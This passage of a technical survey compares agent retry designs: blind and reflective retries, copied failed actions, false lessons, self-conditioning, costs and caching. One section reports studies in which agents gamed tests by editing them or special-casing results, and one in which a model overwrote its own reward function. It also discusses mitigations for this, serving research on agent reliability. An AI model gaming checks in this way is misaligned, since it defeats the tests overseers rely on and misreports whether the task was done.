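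Yang also derives an ideal length for the chain of tool calls under a fixed budget. This result is unreliable because the expression Yang optimizes is not the formula's failure probability. Under the formula, a shorter chain is always better, since each attempt is more likely to succeed and the budget allows more attempts.

Agents do sometimes copy failed actions from their context, and Yang cites developers who have seen this contamination. But the model provides no evidence of how common it is or how much harm it does.

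### What differs between the studies

| Study | Workspace at the start of the retry | Source of the failure | What the agent saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Reset | Same model | Notice with a transcript, lesson or digest | 5.5 to 9.9 points above a blind retry, not significant |
| Letta | Left as it was | gpt-4o-mini | Nothing, a summary or all actions | Worse with each addition |
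| Hu and colleagues | Left as it was | Same model | Its own earlier actions, no warning | At most 25.5% solved within three runs |

The reset is probably the most important difference. *REPOT* (2026), a study of plans that models write as programs, comes closest to isolating its effect. It inserted 550 errors per model and compared ways of recovering. The most useful records gave the model the last state that the verifier had confirmed, the legal next actions and the error. With this information, a GPT model recovered 94.5% of the time when it restarted from the beginning and 59.6% when it continued from the confirmed state. Restarting was also better for a Gemini model. So the same information helped more after a reset, even though the confirmed state was correct.

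These tasks had exact rules and artificial errors, so the size of the gap may not carry over to coding. But the gap fits the other results, in which a record of a failed attempt seems to help, or at least do little harm, when the agent uses it while working from clean files.

The form of the record also matters. In the same experiment, when given only an error message, the GPT model recovered just 3.1% of the time and Gemini 20.7%, compared with 1.6% and 3.8% with no feedback. This resembles the bare notice, which did little for the Python bugs. The transcripts that helped with those bugs came from short attempts and were truncated. Letta's agents read every action of a long command-line session, and Hu and colleagues' agents might have taken dozens of steps, with only the latest 20 screenshots still visible to them. A long record gives the agent more irrelevant or mistaken material to sort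 through.

It's harder to say how much it matters whose failed attempt the agent sees. An agent may find its own mistaken reasoning convincing again, but reading another model's attempt may teach it little about itself. Hu and colleagues let their trained Qwen model take over Kimi-K3's failed attempts at the step where they went wrong. It solved 16.6% of them within three runs, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself, although Kimi-K3 is far better from a clean start. The Qwen model may have done better because the mistakes weren't its own, but it had also practised recovery, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

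Model strength does not explain the disagreement well either. The estimated gain from seeing the transcript was similar for gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4, and GPT 5.5 still failed most of the time when it had to continue from its own mistakes. A decisive experiment would take one set of failures and retry each with and without the transcript, both in a clean workspace and in the one the failed attempt left behind. Ye and colleagues ran the clean-workspace half, and Letta ran the other half with a different model's failures.

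## Failures that arise only when attempts are linked

When the scaffold passes information from one attempt to the next, an earlier mistake can cause a later one. The agent may copy a failed command from its transcript, act on a false lesson, or learn from repeated rejections how to satisfy the tests without doing the task. The average gains that Ye and colleagues found don't rule this out, because a record of earlier attempts can help on most tasks and still hurt on others.

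To prove that a failure is path-dependent, researchers have to show that the agent would have done better without the earlier material. Some of the best-known evidence does not show this.

### Copying a failed action

Most scaffolds add a failed command and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the agent will then avoid repeating the command. Gumaan tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

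Each test stops a simulated office task just before a tool call. Gumaan took the correct call and broke it in one way, for example by misspelling the tool's name or leaving out an argument, and ran it to get a real error message. He then calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that call, before the failure and after seeing it recorded. The difference is the corrective gain:

G = log P(call | context before the failure) - log P(call | context with the call and its error)

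A positive gain means that the record made the failed call less likely, as intended. The gain was negative for all six models and averaged -17.4 in natural log units, so the call became about 35 million times as likely. The increase can be this large only because any exact string of that length starts out extremely unlikely. Per token, the probability rose by a factor of about 2.8.

A second measure is easier to interpret. Gumaan calculated the failed call's share of the combined probability of that call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. This share rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 afterwards. The correct call also became more likely, since it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its probability rose much less.

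The record could have this effect because it contains the text of the call or because of what it says about the call. To separate the two, Gumaan also recorded the same call with a neutral reply that mentioned neither success nor failure:

- Surface form: log P(call | call with a neutral reply) - log P(call | context before the failure)
- Meaning: log P(call | call with its error) - log P(call | call with a neutral reply)

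The contributions of surface form and meaning add up to -G. For the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, surface form contributed 9.9 and meaning 4.0, for a total of 13.9. Averaged over the six models, surface form accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message should have made the failed call much less likely, but it made the call slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the argument.

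Gumaan repeated the test with three of the models on short Python programs. The error message pushed the models away from the failed program, but far too weakly to offset the copying. The wording of the message also made little difference on the office tasks. A longer error that named the right argument did not measurably help, while an error that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely. Recording the same failure twice made a repeat even more likely.

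The main limit of this experiment is that Gumaan wrote the mistakes himself, to give every model the same items. Most of the failed calls were therefore ones the model would not have made, and at temperature 0 no model would have made any of them before the failure. When an agent makes a failed call itself, it was probably already likely to make that call, so a record of the failure can't raise the probability as much. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick up a mistake from its context, which is a slightly different danger from repeating its own.

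The models also differed widely. At temperature 0, they would have copied the failed call exactly after seeing it on an average of 19% of items, but the rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models and at most 3% for the other three.

Nobody has yet shown that large models behave this way. Within each family, the effect was weaker in the larger models, mainly because they copied less. A straight line through the six results puts the effect at zero at 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. In the coding results, by contrast, the stronger models gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4 both tended to do better with a transcript than without one. Success rates don't show how often an agent copied a failed edit, but copying can't have been the main effect in those retries.

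### Why a clean restart repeated most

In Gumaan's runs on 24 tasks at temperature 0, the agent, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made its own mistakes. The scaffold handled failed calls in six ways.

| What the scaffold did with a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
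| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept both and blocked the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used the description and the block together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed step | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The agent repeated itself most when the scaffold deleted the failed step, because the model ran without sampling and so produced the same call again from the restored context. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about blind retries that use sampling.

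The table also qualifies the headline result. The agent repeated its own mistakes far less often when the failed call stayed in view than when it was removed. Keeping the call may still have encouraged copying, but it also changed the context, which mattered more under deterministic decoding. Gumaan concludes that the context should change after a failure, but that the failed call itself should not be the change.

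Replacing the call with a description satisfies this rule. The scaffold writes the description from the error type, without an extra call to the model. On the test items, this removed 76% of the average effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, worked at least as well, which confirms that the benefit came from removing the call's text. But a description can also leave out something the agent needs. If the mistake is in one particular value, the agent may have to see that value to correct it.

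Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. The description lowered the number solved from ten to eight, and blocking repeats left it at ten. In one run, the blocked agent kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which counted as a new action even though the agent had not reconsidered anything.

The instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the number of tasks solved to 14 but had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why it helped. In one passage, he writes that the instruction increased repetition and that the description raised success. The results table shows the reverse in both cases and is the better guide. The experiment used one small model and 24 tasks, so these differences in success are too weak a basis for designing a scaffold for a larger model.

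### Lessons about the wrong task

An agent needs to see the text of a failed action to copy it, so showing it a written lesson instead should mostly prevent copying, but the lesson can be false. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) looked for false lessons in existing logs of a Reflexion agent that had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old.

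Dixit and colleagues first looked for lessons that had stopped changing. Their reflection repetition rate is the share of lessons after the first that closely match an earlier one, with a text similarity of at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent writes five lessons and two of the last four closely match earlier ones, the rate is 0.5. They call a memory frozen when the rate is 0.5 or more.

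Of the 50 tasks with at least one lesson, 16 had a frozen memory. None of the 121 lessons on those 16 tasks mentioned the task's object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave. The scaffold had shown the agent the correct task at the start of every attempt.

The mug case is clearly a false belief that survived many resets. The count of 121 is less clear, because a lesson can be useful without naming the object. Advice to open the drawers before searching the shelves, for example, would count as false even if it helped. Dixit and colleagues found that the repetition rate correlated strongly with the number of attempts a task took (0.81), but part of that correlation arises simply because each new lesson has more earlier ones to match.

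To find out whether the lessons caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with up to ten attempts each, emptying the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved only two tasks, each in one attempt, compared with seven and eight in the original logs. They conclude that memory did harm in those two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard.

Even the two rescues are weak evidence. If "one trial" means the first attempt, the lessons cannot explain the difference, because the original agent had none on its first attempt either. If trials are counted from zero, the agent succeeded on its second attempt, and one rerun per task is too few to tell whether the empty memory helped or the agent was lucky.

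A larger problem is that the results table contradicts itself. In it, the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks, but also took between 2 and 14 trials to solve each one. The trial numbers add up to exactly 121, the number of lessons, so the column may really count lessons. The contradiction would remain even then, because the agent wrote a lesson after each failure and had 15 attempts, so a task with only two lessons very probably ended in success on the third attempt.

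On either reading of the column, the original agent appears to have solved 12 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, despite its false lessons. The agent without memory solved two. This would reverse the paper's conclusion about most of these tasks. Even a bad lesson may have changed the context enough to keep the agent from failing the same way each time, or the provider's model may have changed between the original logs and the rerun.

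Dixit and colleagues tried to prevent false lessons by giving the model evidence from the transcript. A small program found repeated actions and actions that had no effect, and added them to the prompt for the next lesson. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. However, the new prompt also restated the task, so the model could have named the right object without using the evidence.

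The same method gave mixed results on four HumanEval programming problems. The agent solved two of them before and two after, gaining one and losing another. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on the first attempt and wrote no lessons for them; the rate rose on the other two.

When Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with a newer model, gpt-4o-mini, all 142 lessons named the right object, but the agent still solved only two tasks. It also failed in a new way, by copying numbered plans from some lessons into its actions, which the simulator could not interpret. False lessons are therefore a risk for an agent that is told only that it failed, but how often current models produce them is unknown.

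### Mistakes that make later mistakes more likely

Mistakes that nobody has pointed out can also mislead an agent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number between -99 and 99. In every turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Errors add up over a long task even if the accuracy of each step stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of each step also falls. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

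They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model became, an effect they call self-conditioning. This probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so errors in the history make further errors more likely.

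Using a larger model did not solve the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, so context length no longer hurt their accuracy. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing a pattern of wrong answers. Alternatively, the models may have been less exposed to the pattern because the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

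Since most current agents reason before they act, this result makes self-conditioning seem less of a threat than it was for older models. But a model adding a number to a total can safely ignore almost all of its history, while an agent repairing software has to rely on what it found earlier, including conclusions that may be wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same Qwen3 models, points to the same weakness, since text inserted into the context did much more damage to a counter that the model carried from step to step than to the work within each step.

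Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are judgements from transcripts, with no comparison runs with the earlier mistakes removed, so an agent that repeated an error may have been influenced by seeing it in its history or may have had no better idea.

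The closest parallel to retries is an agent that continues from its failed work without a warning, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. A reflective retry at least tells the agent that the earlier attempt failed. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, shortening the history also helped, because the model then saw fewer of its errors. Asking the model to check its earlier answers gave mixed results. The checks used up the context, and the models made mistakes in them too.

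In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in ordinary conversations with a newer model. They had GPT-5.2 write the next reply at each point in 150 real conversations between users and chatbots, given the history up to that point. Another model judged that 104 of the 729 replies (14.3%) had carried over something harmful from an earlier reply. In one example, a user received code for one method of plotting data, then asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting that made sense only for the old method, which introduced a bug.

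Huang and colleagues then took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, such as old code or false facts, and replaced all the earlier chatbot replies with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 wrote its replies again, the judge found no such problems in any of them, which shows that a long context alone did not cause them. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context. It also lacks a useful control, since the flagged replies were not generated again with the original history to see how many problems disappeared by chance.

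The earlier replies in the recorded conversations came from another chatbot, so GPT-5.2 was continuing from mistakes it had not made. Still, the finding suggests that the problem persists in newer models. On school mathematics questions that users revealed piece by piece, models also recovered some of their lost accuracy when the scaffold removed the models' earlier replies.

When the scaffold replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, new replies were often as good as or better than those written with the full history, and the context was about an eighth as long. Removing the earlier replies altogether gave slightly lower quality. These results come from conversations rather than failed attempts, but they support passing on a short record instead of everything the model wrote.

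### Learning to pass the check

In the failures described so far, the later attempt gets worse at the task. A later attempt can also get better at passing the tests without doing the task. Reflective retries are efficient because the agent can rule out what has failed, but this can also push it towards gaming the tests.

Suppose a test is wrong and rejects every honest solution. An agent has a 60% chance of trying its favourite honest fix, 20% and 10% chances of trying two others, and a 10% chance of gaming the test by writing something that only satisfies it. A blind agent has the same 10% chance of gaming the test on every attempt, so it has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in four attempts. A reflective agent rules out each fix that fails. If it tries the honest fixes from most to least likely, its chance of gaming the test rises from 10% on the first attempt to 25%, 50% and then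 100% on the next three.

An agent that thinks a test is wrong should stop and report it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat instead. The researchers altered the tests of real software tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if they found a faulty test. An agent could then pass only by cheating, usually by changing the tests or writing code for the particular test case. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other.

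Agents normally had several chances to submit a solution and saw which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback by comparing results from this setup with those from a single submission, averaged over all their models.

| | One submission | Several submissions with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed with the original tests | 80% | 83% |
| Cheating on tasks with contradictory tests | 33% | 38% |

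Feedback increased cheating by more points than it increased ordinary success, but the two rows describe different tasks, and most real tasks have usable tests. If cheating does four times as much harm as a correct solution does good, feedback is worthwhile on these figures as long as fewer than about 13% of tasks have contradictory tests. The true limit may be lower, since agents sometimes cheated on the original tasks too, which could explain some of the three-point gain in success.

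The comparison also doesn't prove that agents learned to cheat from the feedback, because several submissions give an agent more chances to cheat even if it learns nothing from its failures. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest solutions fail. This is plausible, but the experiment would need a third group with several blind submissions to show it.

The setup in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) is closer to a reflective retry, because models reflected repeatedly on their earlier attempts at tasks they could win dishonestly. This led o1-preview, o1-mini, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini to find serious ways of gaming the task without special training to do so. Training gpt-4o-mini with such reflections made it game tasks more often, and in very rare cases it overwrote its own reward function. The result comes from 2024 models and shows that reflection can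 lead to gaming, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

Newer evidence from coding agents is only suggestive. In the repair study by Ye and colleagues, patches written after the agent saw a transcript failed other tests more often, but an honest, narrow repair can also break something else.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing what the agent may do after a failure. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss in performance on the original tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

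Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered honest success. Giving the agent read-only access to the tests preserved honest success and prevented it from editing them, which helped most with models that cheated mainly that way. In a retry loop, a scaffold could report the errors from some tests and keep others hidden for the final check. The agent would still learn from its failures, but it would also have to pass tests it hadn't seen.

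### The mistake that a blind retry draws again

Blind retries avoid all these effects, but the agent remains as likely to make the original mistake as before. Linking attempts may make that mistake more or less likely.

The difference matters most when a loop is long. Suppose a blind agent succeeds 30% of the time on each attempt at a task. A reflective agent starts with the same 30%, and a true lesson then raises its chance to 50% on every later attempt. A false lesson lowers it to zero, and the agent never abandons it. The largest share of false lessons that still leaves the reflective agent level with the blind one depends on the number of attempts:

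| Maximum attempts | Blind agent succeeds | Reflective agent, lesson always true | Share of false lessons at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 65% | 40% |
| 4 | 76% | 91% | 25% |
| 8 | 94% | 99% | 8% |

If a reflective agent draws a false lesson from its first attempt, the lesson spoils one later attempt when the agent gets two in total, and seven when it gets eight. The agent can therefore tolerate false lessons more often in a short loop than in a long one. Blind retries have the advantage in a long loop because one bad attempt cannot ruin the rest.

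This advantage disappears if the blind agent has almost no chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance, eight attempts give it less than an 8% chance of succeeding at least once, and even an unreliable lesson may be worth trying. The example also assumes that the agent never discards a false lesson. An agent that discarded one after a single failed attempt would lose much less.

A scaffold can help with that by clearing the memory when a new lesson nearly copies an old one. It could detect this with the text comparison used for the reflection repetition rate, which needs no extra model call. Dixit and colleagues did not test this restart rule, and an empty memory seems to have made most of the 16 tasks harder in their reruns, which is a reason for caution. A restart would need enough randomness, or a different starting instruction, to keep the agent from repeating the original mistake.

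## What each design costs

Each further attempt at a hard task adds to the bill. Four easily confused figures help show whether the attempts are worthwhile. The cost per attempt is the price of one run, whether or not it succeeds. The cost per completed task is the total spending, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. The cost per additional completion is the extra spending on one more attempt divided by the number of extra tasks it solves. Waiting time is how long the user waits for an answer, which parallel attempts can shorten without lowering the bill.

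In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, half have an 80% chance of success per attempt and half have a 20% chance. If each attempt costs $1, one attempt at every task solves 500 of them, at an average of $2 per solved task. Retrying the 500 failures costs another $500 and solves 160 more. Those 160 cost $3.13 each, but the overall average rises only to $2.27. A third round costs $4.25 per additional solved task, while the average rises only to $2.49.

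### Why blind retries raise the cost per completed task

Huang calls this rise the retry tax and proves that it occurs because tasks differ in difficulty. The proof assumes that each task's success probability stays the same across attempts, that attempts are independent, and that every attempt costs the same, c.

Let P be a task's success probability and K the maximum number of attempts. The expected number of attempts at the task is

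G = 1 + (1-P) + (1-P)² + … + (1-P)^(K-1)

because the scaffold makes each further attempt only if all the earlier ones failed. The chance of solving the task is P·G. Writing E[ ] for the average over all tasks, the loop spends c·E[G] per task and solves a share Q = E[P·G]. A single attempt costs c/E[P] per completed task, so the retry loop's cost per completed task, relative to a single attempt's, is

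R = E[P]·E[G] / E[P·G] = 1 - Cov(P, G)/Q

Cov(P, G) is the covariance, which is negative here because easy tasks (high P) succeed early and need few attempts (low G). R is therefore above 1 unless all tasks are equally hard. With two attempts, G is 2 - P and the covariance is minus the variance of P. In the example, R is 1 + 0.09/0.66 = 1.14, which matches the rise from $2 to $2.27.

If every task had a 50% chance instead, the second round would cost $500 and solve 250 tasks, still $2 each. The average rises because of survivor selection, not merely because of paying for failures. For the same reason, the cost per additional completion never falls from one attempt to the next.

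### Prices from recorded runs

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the costs of running OpenHands on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with eight models and four runs per task. Huang used the GPT-5 runs to estimate what a retry loop would have cost. He took each task's four runs in every possible order, stopped each order at the first success or at the cap, and averaged the results.

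| Maximum attempts | Tasks solved | Spending per task | Cost per completed task | Cost per additional completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

Each completion gained from a fourth attempt costs $10.14, nearly eight times the average of $1.32.

Most of the increase in cost per completed task comes from the falling success rate. Later attempts, made on the tasks that remained, cost only slightly more than the first, about $0.48 each compared with $0.42. If every attempt had cost the same, allowing four attempts would still have raised the cost per completed task by about 75%, instead of the recorded 90%.

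These figures come from replaying one configuration's recorded runs, so no scaffold retried a task. Huang repeated the calculation on two other sets of records. For 12 agent configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues had run on SWE-bench Verified, four attempts raised the cost per completed task by a median of 77%, if every attempt is assumed to cost the same. The median increase was only 24% for four configurations on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airline and telecom users. The results for OpenHands and the 12 configurations are similar, but neither independently confirms the other because both come from the same 500 tasks.

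The cost of a single attempt varies too. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of the four runs at a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs more often revisited and re-edited the same files, so a spending limit on each attempt might save money without losing many fixes, although the study did not test one. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

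### Cost per fix with a failure record

A failure record makes the next attempt more expensive, but it can lower the cost per fix if it raises the success rate enough. The cost per fix is the average price of a retry divided by its success rate. The prices that Ye and colleagues recorded for their Python bugs allow a rough comparison.

| What the retry received | gpt-5.4-mini, price per retry | gpt-5.4-mini, cost per fix | gpt-5.4, price per retry | gpt-5.4, cost per fix |
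|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.021 | $0.070 | $0.084 | $0.193 |
| Transcript | $0.025 | $0.064 | $0.095 | $0.176 |
| Lesson | $0.030 | $0.081 | $0.115 | $0.227 |

The transcript has the lowest cost per fix with both models and the lesson has the highest, partly because the lesson needs its own model call. But these costs depend on differences in success rate that are not statistically significant. With gpt-5.4-mini, the transcript has to add 5.7 points to the blind success rate to match blind retries on cost per fix. Its estimated gain was 9.4 points, with an interval from slightly below zero to 18.9. If the blind rate stays at 29.8%, that interval puts the transcript's cost per fix between 5 and 9 cents. The lesson would have to add almost 13 points to break even, and its estimated gain was 7.2.

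The transcript's advantage also disappears if a patch must pass the project's other tests to count as a fix. A fix from gpt-5.4-mini then costs 7.4 cents with a blind retry, 7.6 with the transcript and 8.4 with the lesson.

A developer who values a fix at much more than a few cents, say $1, should choose a design mainly by its success rate rather than its cost per fix. At the estimated success rates, adding transcripts to 1,000 retries would cost $4 and produce 94 more fixes, or about 4 cents per extra fix. Adding lessons to those retries instead would cost $9 and produce 72 more fixes, or about 13 cents each.

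Longer retry loops use more of their tokens on questions the agent keeps failing. Simhadri's Reflexion agent, which had up to seven attempts per question, used about five times the tokens of a single attempt on HotpotQA, while a vote among three independent attempts used about three times. In one of the three sets of runs, Reflexion averaged 3.2 attempts per HotpotQA question, so each attempt used roughly 1.6 times the tokens of a single-attempt run. The extra tokens include the reflections and the longer prompts, and harder questions may also take more tokens.

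Half of the HotpotQA questions in those runs took fewer than 21,000 tokens, but the average was almost 48,000. The ten questions that used the most tokens all ended in a wrong answer when the loop ran out of attempts. Reflexion would have used even more tokens without the answer key, which the scaffold used to determine when to stop.

The task also affects which design uses fewer tokens per additional correct answer. On HotpotQA, Reflexion used about 490,000 extra tokens for each correct answer it added over a single attempt, and voting used about 310,000. On FEVER, Reflexion used about 94,000 and voting about 660,000, although voting's gain there was only 1.1 points and could easily be noise.

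### How accumulated records add up

Ye and colleagues gave each retry a record of only one failed attempt. In a longer loop that keeps every record, total input tokens grow faster than the number of attempts, because the agent resends its whole context to the model at every step.

Suppose each failed attempt leaves a record of L tokens and each attempt takes S model calls. The second attempt carries one record, the third carries two, and attempt K carries K-1. Over all K attempts, the records add

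S·L·(1 + 2 + … + (K-1)) = S·L·K(K-1)/2

tokens of input. With records of 10,000 tokens, 30 calls per attempt and four attempts, this is 30 × 10,000 × 6 = 1.8 million tokens. For comparison, an attempt whose context grows by 1,000 tokens per call sends about 435,000 tokens of its own history, or 1.74 million over four attempts. The records therefore roughly double the input. With eight attempts they would add 8.4 million tokens.

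The formula gives the number of tokens a task uses when it runs all its allowed attempts. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the loop stops at the first success, the average for a task allowed four attempts falls from 1.8 million tokens to about 800,000.

Keeping only the latest record reduces the total to S·L·(K-1), or 900,000 tokens in the four-attempt example. Keeping three records saves no tokens across four attempts, but across 12 it cuts the total from 19.8 million tokens to 9 million.

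Shorter records save more tokens. Lessons of 300 tokens each would add only 54,000 tokens over four attempts, plus 30,000 for the model to read three transcripts to write them. In the study whose prices are given above, the lesson cost more than the transcript because the agent made at most eight calls per attempt. It therefore sent the transcript only a few times, while the lesson always required an extra call. In attempts with dozens of calls, the transcript would probably cost more.

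With caching, the provider stores its processing of a context and charges less for these repeated tokens when a later call begins with the same text. If storing a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price, then over 30 calls each record costs as much as 1.25 + 29 × 0.1 = 4.15 normal readings instead of 30. The 1.8 million tokens cost as much as about 250,000 uncached ones, or 215,000 if the cache also lasts from one attempt to the next.

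The scaffold can lose much of this saving if it arranges the context badly. Caches usually require the text to match from the beginning, so adding each new record after the old ones preserves the match. Dropping the oldest record changes the text near the start, so the provider has to process everything after it again. The cache can also expire while the agent waits for a slow test.

Long contexts can still be expensive with caching. When Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest expense in every phase of the work, despite its low price per token. Caching also doesn't shorten the context, so old records can still distract the agent.

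### Waiting time

With a 30% chance of success per attempt and a cap of four, a sequential blind loop makes 2.53 attempts on average, which takes about 76 minutes if each lasts half an hour. Running all four in parallel cuts the wait to 30 minutes but uses almost 60% more attempts. Running two at a time takes three attempts and 45 minutes on average.

A scaffold that compares the answers from all parallel attempts has to wait for the slowest one. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) measured waiting times for models that revise documents and other work produced in a conversation. The waiting time for serial reflection grew roughly in proportion to the number of model calls, while parallel sampling stayed below 1.5 times the basic method's time, even with more samples. With a reliable test, the scaffold can stop the other attempts at the first success, which saves time and some computation.

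In the study by Ye and colleagues, writing a lesson added 21 to 23 seconds to the wait for a reflective retry. That delay could matter in a chat but would hardly matter in a loop where each attempt takes half an hour.

Token counts are a poor guide to waiting time when an agent uses tools. An agent that writes a short command and then waits ten minutes for the tests uses few tokens but a lot of time. *Timely Machine* (2026) adds the time spent generating text to the time spent running the tool at each step. Even without tools, the method that uses fewer tokens can take longer. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a single long chain of reasoning made better use of its tokens, but parallel chains did better under a time limit. One model with 32 billion parameters produced only about 23 tokens per second in a single chain.

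### The extra work of tree search

Tree search adds model calls within each attempt. If the model proposes five actions at a step and rates each one separately, that step takes ten calls instead of one. The five proposals share a context, so caching reduces the input cost, but the scaffold still has to run each action to get its result.

The scaffold also has to save states and return to them. Restoring the files isn't enough if a running program still holds data from the abandoned branch. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this work on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A 30-iteration search saved the state about 26 times and restored it about 28 times.

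Rebuilding a state by copying the original files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds on average, or more than six minutes over a whole search. Copying the files accounted for 4% of that time. Two existing sandboxes that save complete virtual machines restored a state in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, but took about a second to save one. Saving and restoring together took 41.5% of the running time on one sandbox and 46.3% on the other.

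DeltaBox saves only what has changed and does most of its work while the model is generating text. It restored a state in about 2 milliseconds, and total overhead fell to 1–2% of the running time. An average step changed 12% of the program's memory, so 26 states saved this way would take about as much space as four full copies of that memory.

DeltaBox's own developers ran these tests, and the percentages depend on the model's speed. On the slower-saving sandbox, saving and restoring states took about 40 seconds per search, which implies that the model calls and actions took only about a minute. If they took ten minutes, the same 40 seconds would be about 6% of the running time. Slow restoration therefore matters less when tree search uses a slow model, but the extra model calls then take longer.

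### When one more attempt is worth its price

The table compares the designs with a cap of four attempts and 30 model calls per attempt. It assumes that each attempt has a 30% chance of success whatever the agent sees, so a record that helps the agent would lower the number of attempts. The record token counts are for tasks that use all four attempts. They assume transcripts of 10,000 tokens and lessons of 300, before caching.

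| Design | Average attempts paid for | Input added by records | Other extra work | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, in sequence | 2.5 | None | Resetting the files | 2.5 attempts |
| Blind, in parallel | 4, or fewer if the scaffold stops the rest | None | Four separate workspaces | At most the slowest attempt |
| All lessons | 2.5 | 84,000 tokens, including reading the transcripts | Up to three calls to write lessons | 2.5 attempts plus the lesson calls |
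| Latest transcript | 2.5 | 900,000 tokens | Resetting the files | 2.5 attempts |
| All transcripts | 2.5 | 1.8 million tokens | Resetting the files | 2.5 attempts |
| Tree search within attempts | Many partial attempts | Depends on what branches share | Proposals, ratings, and saved files and programs | Depends on depth and parallel branches |

One more attempt is worth making if

v·q - h·f > c

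where v is the value of a correct result, q is the chance that the attempt produces one, h is the harm done by accepting a wrong result, and f is the chance of that happening. The cost c should include the model, the tests, restoring the workspace and the delay. If a person or a stronger model could do the task for less than the result is worth, v should be no higher than their price.

The chance q has to be estimated from tasks that have already failed as many times as the one being retried. With OpenHands, using the first attempt's 59.7% success rate would put the cost of a fourth attempt at about $0.81 per completion, when the actual cost is $10.14. Leaving aside false passes and other costs, on these figures a developer should allow two attempts if a fix is worth $5, three if it is worth $8, and at least four if it is worth $12.

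Under Huang's assumptions, a developer using blind retries can stop at the first attempt that isn't worth its price, because later attempts will help no more than that one. With reflective retries, a later attempt can help more than an earlier one. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), a Reflexion agent with an 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 34.8% of the questions on the SearchQA benchmark with one attempt, 37.1% with two and 41.3% with three.

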